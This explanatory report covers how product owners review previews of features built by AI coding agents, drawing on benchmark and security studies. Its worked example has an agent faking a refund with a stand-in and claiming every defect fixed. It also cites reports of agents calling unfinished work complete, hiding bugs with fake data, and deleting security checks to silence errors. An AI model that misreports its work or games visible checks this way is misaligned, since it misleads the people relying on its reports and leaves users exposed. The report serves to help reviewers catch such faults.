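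The network panel shows whether pressing "Refund" sent a request and how the server responded. A status code in the 400s usually means the server refused the request, and one in the 500s means the server failed while handling it. If the page shows "Refunded" after either, that message is wrong. If it shows "Refunded" and the browser sent nothing, the button may be a mocked feature, one whose interface responds although the work behind it is faked or missing.

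Many console errors are harmless, so a reviewer who reports every one will raise many false alarms. Reviewers can sensibly follow the scoring rules of *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated web pages. These rules treat a console error as critical if it comes with a malfunction that the user can observe, and ignore a font or icon that failed to load if the page still works without it. A product owner who can't interpret an error message can copy it into her review comment for the engineer.

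Reviewing too quickly also causes false alarms. *GUITestScape* (2026) compared AI testers, one of which reported a display defect on a page that was still loading and a navigation defect after clicking the wrong post. The same model in a different setup waited, tried again and found that the page and the navigation both worked. Previews that shut down while idle are slow to restart, so human reviewers should also wait and repeat the action before reporting a fault.

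### An older feature, and the report to the agent

Finally, the product owner creates an ordinary invoice, pays it with the test card and confirms that its status changes to "Paid". She tests payment because paying and refunding both change an invoice's status, so a mistake in one could easily break the other.

Retesting everything would be safer but slow. Mancas and Mancas spent more than 56 hours testing their application and describing its faults, while the agent worked for about three hours and twenty minutes. More than 20 of those 56 hours went on a last full retest, which found no regressions (behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it). This was only one medium-sized application, and they couldn't have known beforehand that the retest would find nothing.

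The product owner now has three defects to report: the double refund, the unchanged takings and the unreachable "Confirm" button. For each, she writes what she did, what she expected and what she saw. This detail makes the agent much more likely to fix the problem. When Yao and colleagues named only the area to examine, the five agents they compared repaired between 35.0% and 51.5% of the bugs. When given a description of the bug and the expected behaviour, each repaired about 96%. A vague report such as "Refunds seem a bit off" would leave the agent to find the bug itself, which these agents did badly.

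### How agent-built applications fail as they grow

In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on what such a review is likely to find, because they tested applications after each of a series of changes. They asked coding agents to build applications from 32 descriptions and then extend each one nine times, for a total of 320 requests. They adapted the new features from real websites and phrased the requests as a user would, without saying how to write the code. Fourteen AI models each worked through all 320 requests. The agent kept its code and conversation from one request to the next, but nobody told it which tests had failed, so the results describe applications that no reviewer had corrected along the way.

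After each of the nine follow-up requests, an AI agent ran five tests in a browser. Three covered the new feature, one covered how it worked with an earlier feature, and one repeated a test from an earlier request. For example, one request was to let users pin a link to the top of its group on a site that collects a person's links. One test of the new feature checked that a link returned to its old position when unpinned, rather than dropping to the bottom. In the combined test, the agent moved a link on the management page and checked whether the new order appeared in the preview that visitors would see. The repeated test covered an older feature that shows certain links only at scheduled times.

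Nukrai and colleagues also recorded whether each application built and ran without crashing. They counted a runtime error when an application built but then hit an unhandled error or failed to load part of its own code in the browser. Build errors followed between 0% and 3.1% of requests, depending on the model. Runtime errors ranged from 0.5% for the best model, Fable 5, to 36.6% for the weakest, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, whose build-error rate was only 2.5%. Runtime errors also became more frequent as the applications grew. A passing build on a pull request is therefore weak evidence that the pages will open, so somebody has to open them to check.

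#### Features that have to work together

The researchers summarise a model's results in a score called Grade, which assumes that a user gives up once a request goes badly enough. They multiply each request's average test score by the lowest average among the requests before it, then take the mean over all ten requests. A model that gets half marks on the first request and full marks on the other nine has a Grade of 0.50. If the half marks come on the last request instead, the Grade is 0.95. An early failure lowers the Grade more because it would drive many users away before they saw the rest.

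Fable 5 had the highest Grade, 0.694, although its average test score was 0.897. Across eight of the models, Grade averaged 0.58 for repeated tests of older features, 0.55 for new features and 0.51 for features working together. The differences are modest, but the order was the same for all eight models, and people who checked a sample of the tests marked the combined ones slightly lower than the AI judge did. Among the last three requests for each application, scores also fell as a request relied on more earlier features. The refund button relies on invoices, card payments and the takings page, so the product owner has good reason to check more than the invoice.

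#### Six kinds of failure, and the steps that expose them

To find out why tests failed, Nukrai and colleagues had another AI model classify the failures of four models, which failed between 8.4% and 33.1% of their tests. The table gives each class's share of those failures and an example of that kind of fault in the refund button.

| Kind of failure | Share of failed tests, across four models | How it might affect refunds | Step that would expose it |
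|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data or interface | 21.3–31.2% | An invoice paid in instalments has no refund button | Completing the task on each kind of invoice named in the criteria |
| Wrong data | 11.7–21.3% | An £80 invoice shows a refund of £8 | Comparing the result with a criterion that gives the exact amount |
| Styling | 9.8–18.3% | "Refunded" appears in the red used for overdue invoices | Comparing the page with the request, on a wide and a narrow screen |
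| Build or runtime error | 2.2–17.3% | The invoice page goes blank after a refund | Completing the task with the console open |
| Unsynchronised state | 7.3–12.0% | The takings still include the refunded £80 | Reloading, then looking at other pages |
| Dead control | 7.4–10.5% | Nothing happens when the user presses "Refund" | Completing the task with the mouse, then with the keyboard |

Between 10.1% and 18.2% of the failures fitted none of these classes. The mix of failures also varied with the model's strength. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four, most often left out data or controls. In many of its applications, each page kept its own copy of the data, so something a user added on one page never reached another. Fable 5 rarely broke the application, and a larger share of its failures were wrong values and styling. As agents improve, reviewers will probably meet fewer blank pages and more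 plausible pages with a wrong number. That makes it more useful to put exact amounts in the criteria and less useful to click around to see whether anything breaks.

#### Features that stopped working

When Nukrai and colleagues repeated tests that an application had passed earlier, 5.2% no longer passed in full. Some of these may not be real regressions, because the AI judge could have marked the same behaviour differently the second time. The figure also combines all fourteen models, including weak ones, and several requests could come between the two tests. Changes also fixed some failures, by accident or on purpose, and 21.0% of the tests that had failed earlier now passed.

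Suppose the invoicing application has 20 older features, each with an independent 5.2% chance of breaking. The chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.948²⁰, or about 66%, but retesting one feature at random would catch a regression only about one time in 20. The product owner improves those odds by choosing a feature that shares data with the change, but her single retest leaves the other 19 unchecked. Tests that run automatically after every commit are much better suited to checking those.

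#### What EvoWeb could not find

These figures don't cover several of the procedure's steps. Every EvoWeb application ran entirely in the browser on sample data, with no sign-in or outside services, which ruled out features such as card refunds. The tests used only clicking and typing, without keyboard navigation. Each began in a fresh browser session, so they couldn't show whether a user's saved data would still be there on the next visit. The table includes no faults between two users because of the study's design, but the Focalboard case shows that such faults occur in real applications. An AI model judged every test, and using a different model shifted the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the coding models.

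### How much a short review covers

Even after following all nine steps, the product owner tries the refund button in only a few of the situations that users will create. Suppose the application has three roles (account holder, bookkeeper and client), four invoice states (paid by card, paid by bank transfer, paid in instalments and already refunded) and two screen sizes (laptop and phone). That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 situations.

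If a defect appears in only one of the 24 and the reviewer opens four different ones at random, she has a 4 in 24, or one in six, chance of seeing it. If she would recognise it only half the time, her chance of catching it falls to one in twelve.

Many defects are easier to encounter. If the button wrongly appears to every client, whatever the invoice or screen, the defect occurs in eight of the 24 situations, and a reviewer who tries four at random has about an 83% chance of encountering it. If the button wrongly appears only to clients whose invoices are already refunded, on either screen, the defect occurs in two situations, and the chance is about 31%.

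She can do better by choosing the four:

| Signed in as | Invoice | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Paid by card | Laptop |
| Account holder | Paid in instalments | Phone |
| Bookkeeper | Already refunded | Laptop |
| Client | Paid by bank transfer | Phone |

This selection includes every role, every kind of invoice and both screens at least once, so she will encounter any defect that depends on only one of them, such as a fault that affects all phones. To encounter every defect that depends on two, such as a fault that affects only bookkeepers who look at instalment invoices, she needs 12 situations that pair each role with each kind of invoice, alternating between laptop and phone. She would still miss a defect that needs a particular role, kind of invoice and screen together half the time.

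Choosing browser actions well seems to matter more than taking many of them. Yao and colleagues found that the number of bugs agents fixed did not track how many actions they took in the browser or what share of their work they did there. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 517 browser actions per task and succeeded on 28.0% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 spent only a quarter of its turns in the browser and succeeded on 56.5%.

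Even careful testers miss bugs. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to list all the bugs in 102 AI-generated web applications. After people had tested the applications by hand, an automated tester found a substantial number of bugs they had missed. The researchers then alternated between human and automated testing until the tools found nothing new that people could confirm. The product owner is reviewing alone and has half an hour, so she starts with the situations in which a mistake would cost a client money.

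## Why a page that looks right can still be wrong

The coding agent responds to the product owner's report with a new commit and a comment saying it has fixed all three defects. She opens the new commit URL, presses "Refund" on an £80 invoice and sees a green "Refund sent" banner. The month's takings fall from £2,400 to £2,320. On her phone, she can now scroll down to the "Confirm" button. Everything she reported looks fixed, and she has already spent half an hour on this feature.

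But the payment provider never received the refund. While rewriting the refund routine, the agent ran it on a machine that had no key for the provider, so it wrote a stand-in that answers every refund request with "sent". It left the stand-in in the commit. The product owner could discover the missing refund in a minute by opening the provider's test dashboard, as she did last time, but she is about to approve without checking because the page looks right.

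### Faults that leave the page looking normal

The refund button has become a mocked feature. The simplest mocked features send no request, so a reviewer can spot them in the browser's network panel. This one looks normal there because the browser sends a real request and the back end reports success. It also looks normal after a reload or in a second browser, because the application records the invoice as refunded in its own database. To expose it, the reviewer has to check where the effect should appear outside the application, such as the payment provider's record for a refund or the inbox for an email to the client.

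A page can also show invented data that a reviewer takes for real records. Suppose the agent adds a line under the button, "This client has had 2 refunds this year", and writes the 2 into the page instead of counting the client's refunds. On the live site, the product owner might notice that the number is wrong for a client she knows. In a preview with sample data, every client is fictional, so she can't tell by looking whether the number came from the database or was typed into the code. She can find out by issuing another refund. If the line still shows 2, the page isn't reading the database.

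A wrong total is easy to accept if it moves in the right direction. Suppose she next refunds an £80 invoice that a client paid in two instalments of £40. The takings fall from £2,320 to £2,280, which will satisfy a reviewer who checks only that they fell. They should have fallen to £2,240, but the agent's code subtracted one instalment instead of two. Nothing about £2,280 looks wrong, so the reviewer has to work out the right figure herself, preferably before she sees the page's total.

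An application can show a success message after an error because programmers often write code that catches an error and continues, so that one failed step doesn't crash the whole application. If the refund routine catches the provider's refusal and then continues to the line that displays "Refund sent", the user sees a success message for a refund that failed. The button works whenever the provider accepts the refund, so the product owner has to make a refund fail on purpose to see the fault. Many providers offer test cards for this, and with one of them the page should show an error and leave the invoice marked as paid.

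Reviewers may miss an obvious regression if it is on a page they don't open. The agent made the refund confirmation window scroll on a phone by editing a style that all the application's windows share. As a result, the window for adding a client now opens with its "Save" button below the edge of a laptop screen. The product owner would see this if she opened that window, but she has little reason to when she is reviewing a change to refunds. The engineer can see in the diff that the agent changed a shared style, and can ask her to open the other windows that use it.

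### How often agents leave features unfinished

*The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (Catasta, 2025), a Replit talk about the coding agent the company sells to people who can't program, uses the term "painted doors" for faults such as buttons with no code behind them and screens that show mock data instead of database records. In Replit's internal tests, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every application had at least one broken feature.

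The talk gives no sample size and doesn't define "broken", but the two figures are consistent with each other. If each feature has an independent 30% chance of being broken, an application with ten features has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of having at least one broken feature. Both figures are for the agent's work before testing and repair, so a finished preview should have fewer faults. Catasta was also explaining why Replit had built automatic testing, so the company had a reason to stress the problem.

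Agents have improved since then, and the best one Nukrai and colleagues studied passed the great majority of its tests. Mocked features are probably rarer now, but reviewers who seldom see them have less reason to look for them.

Replit's first agent relied on users to find faults by clicking through the application, and according to Catasta, they didn't want to spend their time that way. The agent's own report is a poor substitute because, Catasta says, models sometimes report a task as complete when it isn't. TechTarget describes an extreme case in which the investor Jason Lemkin spent days building a commercial application with Replit's agent. On the eighth day, he posted that it "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". This is one frustrated user's account, but it describes something worse than an unfinished feature, because the fake data hid bugs he might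 otherwise have seen.

### Judging by looks and judging by use

Visual inspection means judging a change by how its pages look, with little or no use of them. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such judgements with ones based on use. Lovable built 49 applications for the study, each from a written description and a list of required features. Three quality-assurance specialists tested each application by hand and passed or failed every feature. On average, 74% of the features passed.

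The researchers then scored the same applications automatically in three ways. A testing agent they had built, AppEvalPilot, tested each application by clicking and typing. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the source code without running it and separately rated how the application looked. On average, the code ratings were 2.79 times as far from the specialists' scores as the testing agent's scores were, and the appearance ratings were 3.34 times as far.

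In another comparison, on 54 tasks, judging by appearance would have ranked two products in the wrong order. Applications built by Bolt, a competitor of Lovable, scored slightly higher than Lovable's for appearance (0.50 against 0.47) and clearly higher for code (0.69 against 0.58). But when AppEvalPilot tested the applications by using them, Lovable's scored 0.74 and Bolt's 0.54.

This is good evidence that an application's appearance reveals little about whether it works. It is weaker evidence about human reviewers, because a model judged the screenshots, and its prompt asked it to rate appearance, not to guess which features worked. The specialists had also used the applications, which gave the testing agent an advantage in matching their scores. A product owner looking at screenshots might do better than the model, since she knows what an invoice should contain, but she couldn't tell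 from them that the provider never received a refund.

When Devin, Cognition's coding agent, tests its own work, a screenshot taken slightly too early or too late will miss a notification that appears only for a moment (Pesok, 2026, *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*). Devin may then misjudge whether the feature worked. A person who looks away briefly can miss an error message in the same way.

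### Why people accept what they see

Psychologists have studied several reasons why a careful person might approve the refund button. Most of their experiments did not involve reviewing software, so the numbers don't apply directly to it.

People tend to judge an attractive interface as easier to use. *How Warm-Glow Alters the Usability of Technology* (2025) describes experiments in which Tractinsky asked people to rate the looks and ease of use of different keypad layouts. The two ratings were closely linked. To check that people weren't just giving similar answers to consecutive questions, he had one group rate looks in a first round and ease of use in a second, while another group did the reverse.

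Later experiments measured what people could do with an interface as well as what they thought of it. Perrig, Ueffing and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance*, randomly gave 281 people either an attractive or a less attractive version of a web application for a fictional event agency. People who got the attractive version rated it as more usable and also answered more questions about its content correctly, so their ratings may have been partly right.

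In *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance*, Thielsch, Haines and Flacke (2019) gave 331 people a medical information site in either a restrained colour scheme or clashing colours and mixed fonts. Both versions had the same content and functions. People who used the restrained version found it more attractive, but they were no faster or more accurate at the tasks. In an earlier meta-analysis that Perrig and colleagues cite, the average benefit of attractive design to performance was 0.12 standard deviations, which is very small.

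A reviewer's sense that a page works well therefore comes partly from its design. These experiments don't show that attractive pages make people miss faults, because the researchers hid no faults in the pages. The finding still matters for agent-built pages because an agent can produce a tidy layout and a green banner whether or not the feature works.

#### Trusting an automated report

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that usually alerted them when an event needed a response. When the computer failed to alert them, they missed 41% of the events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The product owner is in a similar position when the agent comments that it has fixed everything, although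 she has more time than the students did and fewer things to watch.

Evidence from code review is less clear. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Whether the developers were told that a person or an AI system had written it made no statistically supported difference, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The errors seem to have come from difficulty checking the code rather than too much trust in its author. That is encouraging for reviewers of previews, because looking up a refund in a dashboard takes far less skill than following complicated code.

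#### Missing what is unexpected or has changed

People also overlook large things they aren't looking for. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla into the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. People can also miss changes. In 1998, Simons and Levin had an experimenter stop pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place. Eight of the 15 pedestrians didn't notice.

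The experiments suggest that a reviewer concentrating on the takings figure on an invoice page could fail to see that the "Download" link beside it has disappeared, although nobody should expect reviewers to miss 20 faults out of 24. Looking harder may not help much, since the radiologists were experts searching carefully. Opening the old and new versions side by side should help more, because the reviewer then doesn't have to remember what the page used to contain.

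The criteria that the product owner wrote before her review should also help. Pesok reports that Devin makes fewer false claims about its tests when it writes down the expected result right before each action, which makes it harder to explain away a surprise as a pass. He gives no figures, and an AI agent's errors may have different causes from a person's.

#### Different testers, different faults

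A second reviewer would probably report different problems. In 1998, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same videotapes of people using a program and list the usability problems they saw. Of the 93 problems they listed in total, only 20% appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one.

Testers should agree more often about whether the provider's record contains an £80 refund than about usability problems, which leave plenty of room for opinion. But they will agree only if they both check the record. The product owner's list of defects is therefore a poor guide to how many the preview contains, and a colleague who starts with a different page could find others.

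### What reviewers and builders report

Reviewers say they trust agents less than people. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human and AI authors. Most of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mainly by AI.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written pull requests | AI-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
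| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Would approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts of how they review. If those accounts are accurate, the reviewers are well protected against a convincing mocked feature, but someone who distrusts agents in general may still approve a particular change when busy. The respondents also review code. The survey doesn't cover product owners who open only the preview, and they may trust agents more or less than the respondents do.

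Reviewers' comments on real pull requests give a different impression. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects and used a model to sort reviewers' comments by emotion, excluding those by bots. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's pull requests more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise.

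The researchers also examined whether agents repeat code that a project already contains. For each pull request, they compared every new function with the existing ones and recorded the closest match. The average similarity score was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people. This part of the study covered 617 pull requests from one project, so the ratio may differ in other projects.

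Duplicated code, for example, can leave the page looking right. Suppose the agent writes its own routine for adding up the takings, although the application already has one. Both give £2,320 today. If a colleague later corrects a rounding error in the old routine, the new one will keep the error, and two pages will show different totals.

Huang and colleagues suggest that reviewers may become less vigilant because agents' code looks plausible. This is possible, but they measured the tone of review comments, not approvals or missed duplicates. Reviewers might just be less inclined to get angry with a machine. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* therefore overstates the result when it cites the study as showing that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code. Its advice to search for an existing equivalent of each new function is still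 sound.

People who build software mainly by prompting an AI system often report checking very little. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other informal sources about this way of working, known as vibe coding. They found 132 descriptions of quality-assurance behaviour and sorted them as follows:

| Behaviour described | Number | Share |
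|---|---|---|
| Skipped quality assurance | 48 | 36% |
| Tested or edited the code by hand | 38 | 29% |
| Trusted the code uncritically | 24 | 18% |
| Left the checking to the AI system | 13 | 10% |
| Asked for a new version instead of looking for the fault | 6 | 5% |
| Ran the code to see if it worked | 2 | 2% |
| Tried to check it but got confused | 1 | 1% |

The 2% figure for running the code is probably too low, because the researchers also counted anyone who relied only on the code running without errors as skipping quality assurance. Someone who opens a preview, sees that the page loads and approves it would fit that description.

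These percentages are shares of descriptions, so they don't show how many builders skip their checks. One article could supply several descriptions, and some came from writers describing other people's work. The selection rules also excluded experienced developers who reviewed the code critically and didn't skip quality assurance, so the sample was bound to include few careful people. In their discussion, Fawzy and colleagues mistakenly treat the 29% as a share of experienced developers.

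Self-reports also can't include faults that people never noticed, and better sampling wouldn't change that. Of 114 comments on code quality, Fawzy and colleagues classed 68% as "fast but flawed" and only one as describing misleading confidence. Many vibe coders evidently know that their code has faults, but the review can't show how many others wrongly believe that a mocked feature in their application works.

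### What the product owner can judge best

Part of the product owner's job is to judge the page itself, although critics of preview review can fairly say that a page is poor evidence of what happens behind it. She dislikes the words "Refund sent", for example, because she knows that a card refund can take days to arrive and that clients who read "sent" will ring up to ask where their money is. She wants "Refund requested", with a note about the delay. The old wording could pass every automatic test, and checking the provider's dashboard would not reveal the problem.

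She can also judge intent most directly, because she asked for the refund button. GitHub similarly argues that reviewers in general know about past incidents and working habits that nobody recorded in the repository, and that an agent doesn't. This argument rests on experience rather than measurement, but it fits the product owner's decision about bank transfers, which the agent could only have guessed.

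Researchers who automate such judgements still use people as their standard. Bian and colleagues assessed their testing agent by how closely it matched human specialists. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes training an AI system on websites with deliberately added usability defects. The researchers worried that these defects might not reflect what people find hard to use, so they also asked designers to choose the more usable of two sites. The designers tried the sites' functions before choosing, because screenshots wouldn't have been enough to judge usability.

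Those researchers also expected the designers to disagree fairly often, partly because the same model had built both sites from the same prompt. On matters of taste, then, the product owner's verdict is better evidence of what she wants than of what her clients will like. If the company cares how clients understand the new wording, it should show the page to a few of them.

She types "Looks good, but please change the wording". Before posting it, she opens the provider's test dashboard, which lists no refund. She deletes "Looks good" and reports the missing refund along with the wording change. In the next commit, the agent removes the stand-in and changes the banner, and the dashboard then shows one refund of £80.

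## Defects that the screen does not show

The refund button now works for anyone who uses the page as the product owner did. But anyone can also open the browser's network panel, copy a request, change the invoice number and send it again. Whether that gets them someone else's invoice depends on the application's access control, the server-side rules that decide which user may read or change which data. A preview reveals little about those rules, because the page sends only the requests its programmer expected.

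### A filter in the browser

Suppose the product owner signs in as a florist, one of the businesses in the sample data, and the invoice page lists the florist's five invoices. But the server has sent her browser all 40 invoices in the database, and code in the page hides the 35 that belong to other businesses. The page would look the same if the server had sent only five.

She could have found this by reading the server's response in the network panel, but she looked only at the status code, which showed that the request had succeeded.

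The refund routine has a related fault that leaves no trace even there. It checks that the person making the request has signed in, but not that the invoice belongs to their business. The florist's page has refund buttons only for the florist's invoices, so ordinary use never produces a request to refund one of the plumber's. If the florist copies a refund request and changes the invoice number from 1043 to 2071, the plumber's client gets £80 back at the plumber's expense. The florist's bookkeeper, who has no refund button, can send the same request.

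To test the rules, the engineer writes a program that signs in to different accounts and sends requests straight to the server. He first decides what should happen to a request about one of the florist's invoices:

| Who sends the request | Read the invoice | Refund it |
|---|---|---|
| The florist's account holder | Allowed | Allowed |
| The florist's bookkeeper | Allowed | Refused |
| The client who received the invoice | Allowed | Refused |
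| The plumber's account holder | Refused | Refused |
| Somebody who hasn't signed in | Refused | Refused |

These ten tests take seconds and can run after every commit. Four fail on the agent's latest commit, because the plumber can read the invoice and the plumber, the bookkeeper and the client can all refund it.

The tests for allowed requests matter too, since a server that refused everybody would pass the other six. After each refusal, the program should also check the payment provider's test record, where the product owner found the double refund. The table covers only the requests someone thought to include, so if the agent later adds a way to export invoices, nothing tests it until someone adds a column. A person should decide the expected answers, since tests the agent wrote could repeat its misunderstandings.

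### How common such faults are

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often agent-built applications have security faults. The researchers searched GitHub for traces that the agent products Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project's files, and found 74,800 candidates. They removed trivial projects, tutorials and very large repositories, then kept those in which an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. They audited a random sample of 200 from the 984 web applications that were running at a public address.

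Two coding agents, each working with two sets of security instructions, produced four audit reports on every application. The reports contained 11,150 entries, which the researchers merged into 2,125 candidate vulnerabilities. Another agent traced whether a user's input could reach each fault and tried a harmless attack on the live application, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently examined each remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both judged an attacker could exploit.

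At least one vulnerability was found in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Back-end code contained 52.7% of the vulnerabilities, front-end code 35.9% and configuration the rest. The largest category was broken access control, with 339 vulnerabilities across 64% of the applications, and 77% of those vulnerabilities were in the back end. Even a front-end vulnerability may not show on the page, since much front-end code handles data without displaying it.

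Most of the 1,186 vulnerabilities are probably real, since the two researchers agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It is harder to tell how many the audit missed. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 applications without seeing the reports and found nothing new, from which Deng and colleagues estimate a miss rate below 15%. They use the rule of thumb that if something hasn't happened in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which is 15% for 20 trials. But each trial here was an application, so the 15% limit applies to the share of applications in which such a reviewer would find something new, not to the share of vulnerabilities that the audit missed.

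The audit method also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application. These vulnerabilities are public, so the AI models may have learned many of them in training, although some became public only after training.

The 91% applies to open-source projects that agents wrote almost entirely, typically in little more than a week. It also counts applications whose only vulnerability is minor. The study has no comparison group of applications written by people, and it doesn't show how likely an agent is to introduce a vulnerability when it changes an established application and an engineer reads the diff, as at the invoicing company.

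### Eight failure modes

Deng and colleagues examined the code and history behind each vulnerability and sorted the causes into eight failure modes. They did not study previews, so the last column of this table is an inference from their examples.

| Failure mode | Share of vulnerabilities | Example | Could a preview session expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 55.5% | A page displays outside data without disabling any code in it | Sometimes, if the reviewer enters formatting code as text |
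| Demo-oriented design | 14.7% | The browser stores sign-in tokens in a form that anyone can decode | Rarely, and only through the developer tools |
| Incomplete change propagation | 9.3% | New server routes require a key, but 11 older ones don't | Hardly ever, because the page works either way |
| Function-fix side effects | 8.4% | To get around a sign-in error, the agent adds a second sign-in route with a fixed password | No, and the page works better than before |
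| User-dependent security | 6.1% | The agent exports database backups, and the user publishes them with the code | No |
| Forgotten obligations | 4.2% | A sign-in routine never checks the password | Yes, if the reviewer tries a wrong password |
| Hallucination | 1.1% | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, then continues after the error | No |
| Insecure instructions | 0.8% | The project's own instructions tell the agent to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher | No, but the instructions are in the repository |

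Hidden security rules are requirements that nobody states because an experienced programmer would take them for granted. The ownership check missing from the refund routine is one example. The product owner can test for another by typing a refund reason between HTML bold tags. If the reason appears in bold on the invoice, the application treats users' text as part of the page's code, and an attacker could insert a script the same way. She can notice bold type without security training, but someone probably has to suggest the test to her.

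Defects can be even easier to find when the agent postponed a task and then forgot it. In the sign-in example, the agent had left itself a note to add the password check later, and the application went live without it. Anyone who knew a user's email address could sign in as that user. A reviewer could discover this by entering one wrong password, but she normally enters the right one to get on with her review.

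Demo-oriented design is harder to judge from a preview because a preview is itself a kind of demonstration, so a placeholder that makes the application easy to show also makes it easy to approve. If the placeholder gives every user the same permissions, a reviewer may discover this by signing in as a bookkeeper. If it stands in for encryption without encrypting anything, the page will look the same as it would with real encryption.

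The remaining faults are mostly in places that a preview doesn't display, such as older routes, the repository's files and error-handling code. The rate of insecure instructions may be higher than 0.8%, because the researchers could count only those that survived in the repository or in a comment.

### Repairs that remove a protection

Function-fix side effects deserve more attention than their 8.4% share suggests, because a preview review can encourage them.

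The agent added the filter in the invoicing application's browser code as a repair of this kind. While adding refund statuses, it had changed the server's query for invoices, and the list came up empty because the new query compared each invoice's owner with the wrong ID. The agent removed the comparison instead of correcting the ID, and moved the filtering to the browser. The florist's five invoices then reappeared.

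The two repairs look identical on the screen, and both look better than an empty list. A reviewer who sees "Permission denied" can't tell whether the application has blocked a legitimate action by mistake or has a rule that needs adjusting. She reports the message, and the agent can satisfy her by deleting the check that caused it. She then retests with the same account, so she is unlikely to discover that every other account can now do the same thing.

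To test how often agents repeat their mistakes, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored the code to its earlier state, and asked an agent for the same feature three times each. With ordinary settings, the same or a similar vulnerability came back in 25.7% of the runs. Of the seven failure modes they replayed, function-fix side effects had the highest rate, at 48.1%. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only nine vulnerabilities, but it suggests that these repairs are not one-off mistakes.

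The engineer should therefore read the diff whenever the agent has removed an error message or a refusal, and look for a deleted check. The tests with several accounts are more dependable, because a tired engineer can miss a deleted check when reading the diff. He still has to make sure that the agent hasn't changed the tests too.

### Asking the agent for secure code

The product owner can't see most of these faults, but she can ask the agent to avoid them. Deng and colleagues ran the same 70 cases under eight conditions, changing one thing at a time:

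| Change from the ordinary setup | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asking for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Giving the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Using a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Using a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Giving detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

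Detailed technical instructions did the most harm, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. A product owner who copies technical details she doesn't understand into a request may make the resulting code less secure. In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability came back, the agent had acknowledged the risk but left the code insecure, often adding a warning or a comment. These percentages come from tasks where an agent had already introduced a vulnerability, so they don't show how often a new request produces one.

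In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build six web applications twice, once from a description of their functions and once from the same description plus a list of security requirements. Using scanners and manual tests, Andročec confirmed 51 weaknesses in the versions built without the list and 24 in the versions built with it. All 13 critical or high-severity weaknesses were in the versions built without the list.

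Both versions of each application offered the functions in the description, so someone clicking through them would have had little reason to prefer the safer one. The most serious weakness was a secret written into the code that would let anyone who learned it sign in as any user. Andročec confirmed this weakness only by manual testing. But each version came from a single run, and one person judged all the findings, so the difference might partly reflect chance or that person's judgement.

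The larger follow-up, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), used 100 descriptions and two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to produce 400 applications. Adding a paragraph of security requirements to the prompt reduced scanner findings by about 35%, from roughly 20 per application to 13 or 14, with a similar reduction for both agents. But nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the findings, and most of the reduction was in findings such as missing security headers and cookie settings. A scanner can't determine which users should have access to which invoices, so the result is weak evidence that the agents wrote better ownership checks.

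The paragraph also raised the average number of libraries the agents installed from about three per application to more than six. High-severity findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54, but high-severity warnings about known vulnerabilities in libraries rose from 198 to 344. Much of the increase came through three packages used to store data and sign-in sessions and to protect passwords. Twelve applications used alternatives with the same functions and had no such warnings. That is a small group, and nobody assigned the libraries at random, but Andročec sensibly suggests naming the libraries in the request and checking whatever the agent installs.

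A vulnerable library normally leaves the page unchanged. However, the reviewer might notice another side effect of the security paragraph, a sign-in page that nobody requested. Among 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, the agents installed sign-in or session libraries in 36 applications with the security paragraph and 17 without it.

### Leaks behind working pages

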